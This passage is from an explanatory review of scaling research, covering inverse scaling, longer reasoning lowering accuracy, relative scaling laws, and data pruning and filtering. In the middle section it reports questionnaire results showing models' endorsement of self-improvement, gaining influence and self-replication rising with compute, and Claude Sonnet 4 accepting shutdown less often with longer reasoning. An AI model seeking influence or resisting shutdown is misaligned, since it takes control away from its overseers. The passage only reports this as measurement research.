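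Accuracy can also change direction while a single model is training. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points between about 34 million and 400 billion training tokens. On the sentence-copying task, the largest model's accuracy fell, jumped at around a billion tokens, and then rose and fell again near the end. On Modus Tollens, accuracy changed direction several times at every model size. This may be because the correct answer is always the same, so a slight shift toward "Yes" or "No" changes every answer at once.

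### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can also scale test-time compute by letting a trained model reason longer before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model has to count the objects mentioned in a question. There are always two, such as an apple and an orange, but the question also includes up to five irrelevant mathematical statements.

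Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. One prompt described a board game and a video game and included, as distractors, a 13% probability that they were imported and a statement that the total was probably divisible by two. The answer 2 came up more than once in Claude's reasoning, but it then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed little.

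The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Claude than for R1. R1's accuracy fell only when models chose their own reasoning length. In that setup, Gema and colleagues drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones, so confusion could have made the answers longer instead of resulting from their length. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, Claude's accuracy still dropped but R1's did not.

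Extra reasoning can also lead a model to focus on the wrong facts. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning made it give less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also ran nine of the original Prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. With longer reasoning, accuracy mostly rose or stayed level. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Memo Trap was again an exception, as Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning. Accuracy on four sets of school arithmetic problems showed no strong trend, though the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on them, less than on the misleading counting questions.

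These tests varied how long each model reasoned rather than how large it was, so they do not extend the earlier curves of performance against model size. They show that several of the declines had ended by 2025. Scale may not be the only cause, because the newer models were also trained to reason, and their training data may have included the winning questions, which the contest's organizers had published.

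### Declines inside ordinary benchmarks

Contest entrants deliberately searched for tasks on which larger models do worse, so their results don't show how often this happens on ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. Hakim attributes this to large models giving overlong answers that introduce mistakes. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 points and cut the gap from 44 points to 15.

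The experiment probably overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, and some of those poor results will have been bad luck with a particular wording, so almost any new prompt would bring large and small models' scores closer together. A fairer test would select the problems with one set of models and test brevity on another. Brevity also didn't help on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, where the gap grew slightly. Together with Wei's and Gema's results, these findings suggest that written reasoning helps when a question needs several steps but can hurt when the answer is already obvious.

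Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in models that process images as well as text. They tested 19 models from four families and compared every pair within a family on each category of question. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more of them correctly than the larger one. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), even though overall accuracy mostly rose with size.

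Some of the 375 are surely noise, since only 133 pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. Others are too large to dismiss. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 32 billion scored 62%. Smaller models also did better on this category in the Molmo family. But models in a family can differ in training data and design as well as size, so Saxena and colleagues cannot attribute these gaps to scale alone. Where they found inverse scaling, 87% of the curves changed direction rather than falling throughout. So when a larger model does worse than the next smaller one, the decline is usually local, and the next size up may do better.

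### Uneven progress

A group of questions can also fall behind without getting worse. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measure this by dividing the error on one kind of text by the error on a reference kind. If both errors follow power laws with no floor, the ratio does too:

G = g·C^(r − s)

Here C is training compute, g sets the initial gap, r is the exponent for the reference text and s is the exponent for the other text. As compute grows, the gap closes if s is larger than r and widens if s is smaller, even though both errors fall. With r = 0.10 and s = 0.05, for example, the ratio grows by about 12% for every tenfold increase in compute.

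Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three collections of text, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. Gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. On one collection, the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%. The models also improved on every variety of English, but Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English, while Canadian English caught up somewhat. Varieties with more speakers online tended to improve faster.

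The researchers applied the same method to questionnaires that Anthropic had developed to detect risky tendencies. They measured how much probability a model gave to answers that endorse a risky behavior. Endorsement of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication increased with compute. Endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed roughly flat or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

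This is only mildly reassuring, because the largest of these models used about 25,000 times less compute than the largest PaLM, none had the later training that shapes a chatbot's behavior, and a model may agree with a statement without acting on it. Longer reasoning at test time can also change such answers. On Anthropic's questions about being switched off, Gema and colleagues found that with longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other risk questionnaires they tried showed flat or noisy trends.

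## Can choosing the training data make error fall faster than a power law?

The scaling curves so far describe models trained on whatever data their developers had. A small exponent suggests that many examples are redundant. Sorscher and colleagues showed in a simple mathematical model that pruning these examples can make error fall exponentially, and they found signs of the same effect in image classifiers. But this requires a good way of telling which examples are redundant, and the exponential fall is relative only to the number of examples left after pruning.

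### A teacher, a probe and a student

The mathematical model uses perceptrons, which are one-layer classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each of an example's N numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. Its weights therefore define a flat boundary between the two answers. One perceptron, the teacher, provides the correct labels, and another, the student, tries to recover the teacher's boundary from labeled examples. Pruning works as follows:

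1. The teacher labels a pool of P random examples. The ratio α = P/N measures how large the pool is.
2. A third perceptron, the probe, trains briefly on the pool. Each example's margin is the probe's sum, counted as positive if the probe agrees with the label and negative if it doesn't. A small margin marks a hard example.
3. The fraction f of the pool with the smallest margins stays, and the rest goes.
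4. A new student trains from scratch on the examples that remain.

The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees, so a student 18 degrees off gets 10% of new examples wrong.

Predicting this angle requires averaging over all the random datasets the student might have received. For each dataset, a set of possible students labels every example correctly, and the calculation requires the average logarithm of that set's volume, which is hard to compute directly. The replica method, from statistical physics, instead averages the volume's nth power, as if there were n copies of the student, and then takes n to zero. This gives equations for the error at any pool size, f and probe quality. The derivation assumes that the copies are interchangeable, but its predictions closely matched simulations with N = 200.

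### What pruning does to the curve

Without pruning, the student's error falls as 1/α, a power law with an exponent of 1. The theory predicts that the best examples to keep depend on the size of the pool. When data are scarce, easy examples are more useful because they show roughly where the boundary lies, and keeping only the hard ones is worse than choosing at random. When data are plentiful, the rough position is easy to learn, and only examples close to the boundary help to refine it. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Earlier pruning studies probably missed it because they started with large datasets.

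If f, the fraction of examples kept, stays fixed, for example at the hardest 20%, error first drops exponentially as the pool grows but then returns to a power law with the same exponent of 1. The exponential decline continues only if f shrinks as the pool grows.

A rough calculation shows why. When the student's error is ε, a random new example exposes a mistake with probability ε, so the student learns less often as it improves. If each exposed mistake removes a fixed share of the remaining error, then dε/dα = −k·ε², where k is a constant, and error falls as 1/(kα). If every example is instead close enough to the boundary to be informative, then dε/dα = −k·ε, and error falls as e^(−kα).

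Sorscher and colleagues make this precise by calculating how much each example shrinks the set of students that fit the data. For random examples, this information gain falls toward zero as 1/α. With the best choice of f, it levels off at 1 nat per example, so each new example divides the set's volume by about 2.7.

### Examples kept and examples collected

The exponential curve relates error to the number of examples kept, not the number collected. Apart from any information the selection itself reveals, a student trained on part of the pool should do no better than one trained on all of it, whose error falls as 1/α. Cutting the error tenfold therefore still takes a pool about ten times larger, although at 1 nat per example the kept set would need only about 2.3N more examples, or 460 when N is 200. This pruning reduces the compute needed for training, but not the amount of data a developer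 must collect. It doesn't reduce the amount of labeling either if, as here, the ranking uses the labels.

The choice of examples can also reveal information about the teacher. In the ideal case, the probe matches the teacher exactly, but a developer with such a probe would already have the classifier they wanted. A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, so some of the 1 nat per example must come from the probe's choice of examples. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge this and say it makes error fall faster than exponentially. They also show that if every kept example had exactly the right margin, the student could recover the teacher perfectly from a training set of any size. They regard this as having no practical use because it would require an infinitely large pool.

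Error can fall exponentially even without a probe that already knows the teacher's boundary. In 1992, Sebastian Seung and colleagues showed that it does so when the training examples are those on which a committee of students disagrees most.

### When the ranking is imperfect

A real probe misclassifies some examples; one that is 10 degrees off the teacher has a test error of 5.6%. The examples it ranks as hardest lie along its own boundary, which differs slightly from the teacher's. As f shrinks, the kept examples concentrate around the wrong boundary and stop becoming more informative.

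The theory predicts that with a large pool and a probe 10 degrees off, pruning below 24% of the pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. In the long run, pruning therefore reduces the training set by a constant factor of about 4.2 or 2.2, and the error returns to a power law with the same exponent as before. For small angles, the limit is proportional to the angle, so halving the angle roughly doubles the possible reduction.

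Sorscher and colleagues found a similar pattern on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. When the probe was trained for only 4 passes through the data, a power law set a lower limit on the error, but with 40 passes the error fell below that limit. A better ranking thus takes more computing power, which may cancel the saving if the developer trains only one model. They therefore suggest pruning a large dataset once and using the pruned set to train many models.

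### The evidence from image classifiers

To test the theory on deeper networks, the researchers trained image classifiers on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). They varied both the size of the pool and the fraction kept, then took the lowest error for each number of kept examples. On all three datasets, this best-case curve fell faster than the power law for unpruned data. They trained 300 more models on SVHN to measure the curve in more detail, and an exponential fitted it much better than a power law.

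The safer conclusion from that comparison is that pruning beat the original power law over the range tested. The comparison does not establish that error fell exponentially, because a curve that bends from one power law into a steeper one would also beat a single power law. Caballero and colleagues' broken neural scaling law always ends in a power law, and it also extrapolates well on optimally pruned data. In addition, the main SVHN plot subtracts an estimated error floor of 1.1% from every curve. If that estimate is too high, the curves will seem to steepen more than they do.

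Pruning also helped when models were pretrained on one dataset and then fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) on another. Among models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, those fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 matched, and sometimes beat, those fine-tuned on all of it. Networks pretrained on half of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10 matched those pretrained on the whole of ImageNet.

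### Which metric to use

A pruning metric has to work without a perfect teacher. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten metrics on ImageNet. Memorization, one of the best, measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training set. Ensemble uncertainty measures how uncertain a group of networks' predictions are for an image. Influence measures how much training on an image helps a network label test images correctly.

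The researchers also designed a difficulty metric that needs no labels. A network trained without labels turns each image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar images into clusters. The farther an image is from the nearest cluster center, the harder it is rated. The easy images of black swans, for example, are nearly identical, while the hard ones are unusual.

The table shows the percentage of images for which a network's five best guesses included the correct class, after training on the hardest part of ImageNet according to each metric. A network trained on all of ImageNet scored 90.8%.

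| Metric | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Distance from cluster center (no labels) | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Influence (largest effect) | 90.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 |

Discarding 20% of ImageNet's training images raises error by almost nothing if a good metric selects them, and by only about one percentage point if they are chosen at random, so the metric's contribution is small. Many of the differences between metrics could also be due to chance, since retraining the same network can change its error by about half a point. ImageNet may be an unusually hard test for these metrics, because its creators had already filtered out many uninformative images.

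The label-free metric did about as well as the memorization metric until pruning left less than 70–80% of the data, and it takes much less computation. It could also reduce labeling, because a developer could prune first and label only the remaining images.

All the metrics needed a correction for class balance. In some classes nearly every image counts as easy, so pruning can almost eliminate the class. The researchers therefore kept at least half as many images in each class as they would have by pruning all classes equally. Results were worse without this rule.

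### When pruning does worse than chance

The ImageNet comparison kept at least 60% of the data, but an exponential decline in error would eventually require keeping a far smaller share. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that metrics that score each example separately generally fail when 30% or less of the data remains. Such a metric removes whole regions of the data, and a larger pool doesn't bring them back. For two-class problems, they prove that if the score depends on the labels and the model is flexible enough, keeping less than some fraction of the data leaves error above the best achievable level even with unlimited data, a limit that random pruning doesn't have.

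Noisy labels can make data selection keep misleading examples. In one simulation, examples far from the boundary usually have the expected label but occasionally have the other one. A metric that favors examples with large errors ranks these exceptions as the most valuable. When 20% of the data was kept, most of the remaining examples were exceptions, so the two classes had effectively swapped sides.

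Ayed and Hayou also tested three metrics on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When less than about 30% of the data was kept, the metrics generally did worse than random choice, though one came close to matching it when the scores were computed after one pass through the data. The researchers suggest spending part of the budget on randomly chosen examples from the rejected regions and giving them extra weight in training. In the simulation, this removed the lasting error, and at moderate levels of pruning the method needed only a third to a half as much data as random choice. When only 10% of the data was kept, random choice still did better.

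These results limit Sorscher's claim but don't refute it. Ayed and Hayou's proof assumes a model of fixed size and a growing dataset, whereas in the perceptron theory the number of weights grows with the number of examples, a case they say their theory does not cover. One of their experiments supports the perceptron result, because pruning beat the power law on artificial data with a flat boundary and no label noise, but not when the boundary was curved or the labels were noisy. Heavy pruning therefore seems to need either clean, simple data or a metric that can distinguish hard examples from mislabeled ones. The CIFAR-10 fine-tuning result, with only 10% of the data kept, suggests that a pretrained model can also tolerate more pruning, perhaps because it learned about the discarded regions during pretraining.

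### Filtering web data

Developers of large models already filter the text and images they take from the web, but the best filter depends on how long they plan to train. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied models that learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images. When the models saw 128 million pairs in training, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results, because by then a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

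To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues grouped the data by quality and fitted a scaling law to each group. The exponent was 0.18 for the best tenth of the data, 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, and 0.14 for the web data overall. Ignoring repetition, halving the error above the floor would take about 47 times as much data at an exponent of 0.18, about 140 times at 0.14, and about 1,000 times at 0.10. Selection changed the slope of the curve rather than only shifting it, but error still followed a power law.

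The advantage wears off because the best data run out. In the paper's formula, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the data are repeated. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. The fitted curves predicted the highest ImageNet accuracy from keeping the top 10% for training runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

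This advice differs from Sorscher's, which is to prune harder as the pool grows, because Goyal and colleagues kept the pool fixed and increased the amount of training, so their models repeated the data more often. A developer can use a stricter filter with more raw data, but needs a looser one when training longer on the same data. Goyal and colleagues do not know whether their exponents would hold for a pool 100 times larger.

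Repetition limits filtering for language models too. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that repeating text more than about four times gives negligible gains compared with new text. By that rule, a filter that keeps 10% of a text collection leaves enough text for a training run about 40% as long as one pass through the full collection. The image-caption exponents do not show whether filtering text would also change the slope for language models or only shift the curve.

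### A thousand examples for reasoning

Some of the most extreme pruning happens after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a language model on worked solutions to difficult problems. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extend the perceptron theory to training labels that may be wrong. They also analyze a filter that discards examples whose labels it classifies as incorrect, then selects from the rest by difficulty. This filter addresses the weakness that Ayed and Hayou found with noisy data.

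In their simulations, keeping only a small set of hard examples was best when data were plentiful and the source of the labels was accurate. Otherwise, keeping everything was better. The best choice also changed on ImageNet, where they used a network to label the images and choose which to keep. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that network was trained on only 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million.

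Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the 2024 questions after training on 1,000 selected solutions, compared with 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, models generally scored higher with more data, rising from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the model was already good at most of the questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine its skill, but it still had to learn how to solve the hardest ones.

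The explanation is plausible, but these results test it only weakly. The 2024 competition had 30 questions, so the gap between 56.7% and 53.3% is a single question. The theory covers linear classifiers, and the researchers did not measure its central quantity, the accuracy of the label source, for the language model. They equate it with the model's own skill, although in datasets of this kind a stronger model, such as DeepSeek R1, usually writes the solutions. The model had also been extensively pretrained before it was trained on the 1,000 examples, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn mathematics from those examples alone.
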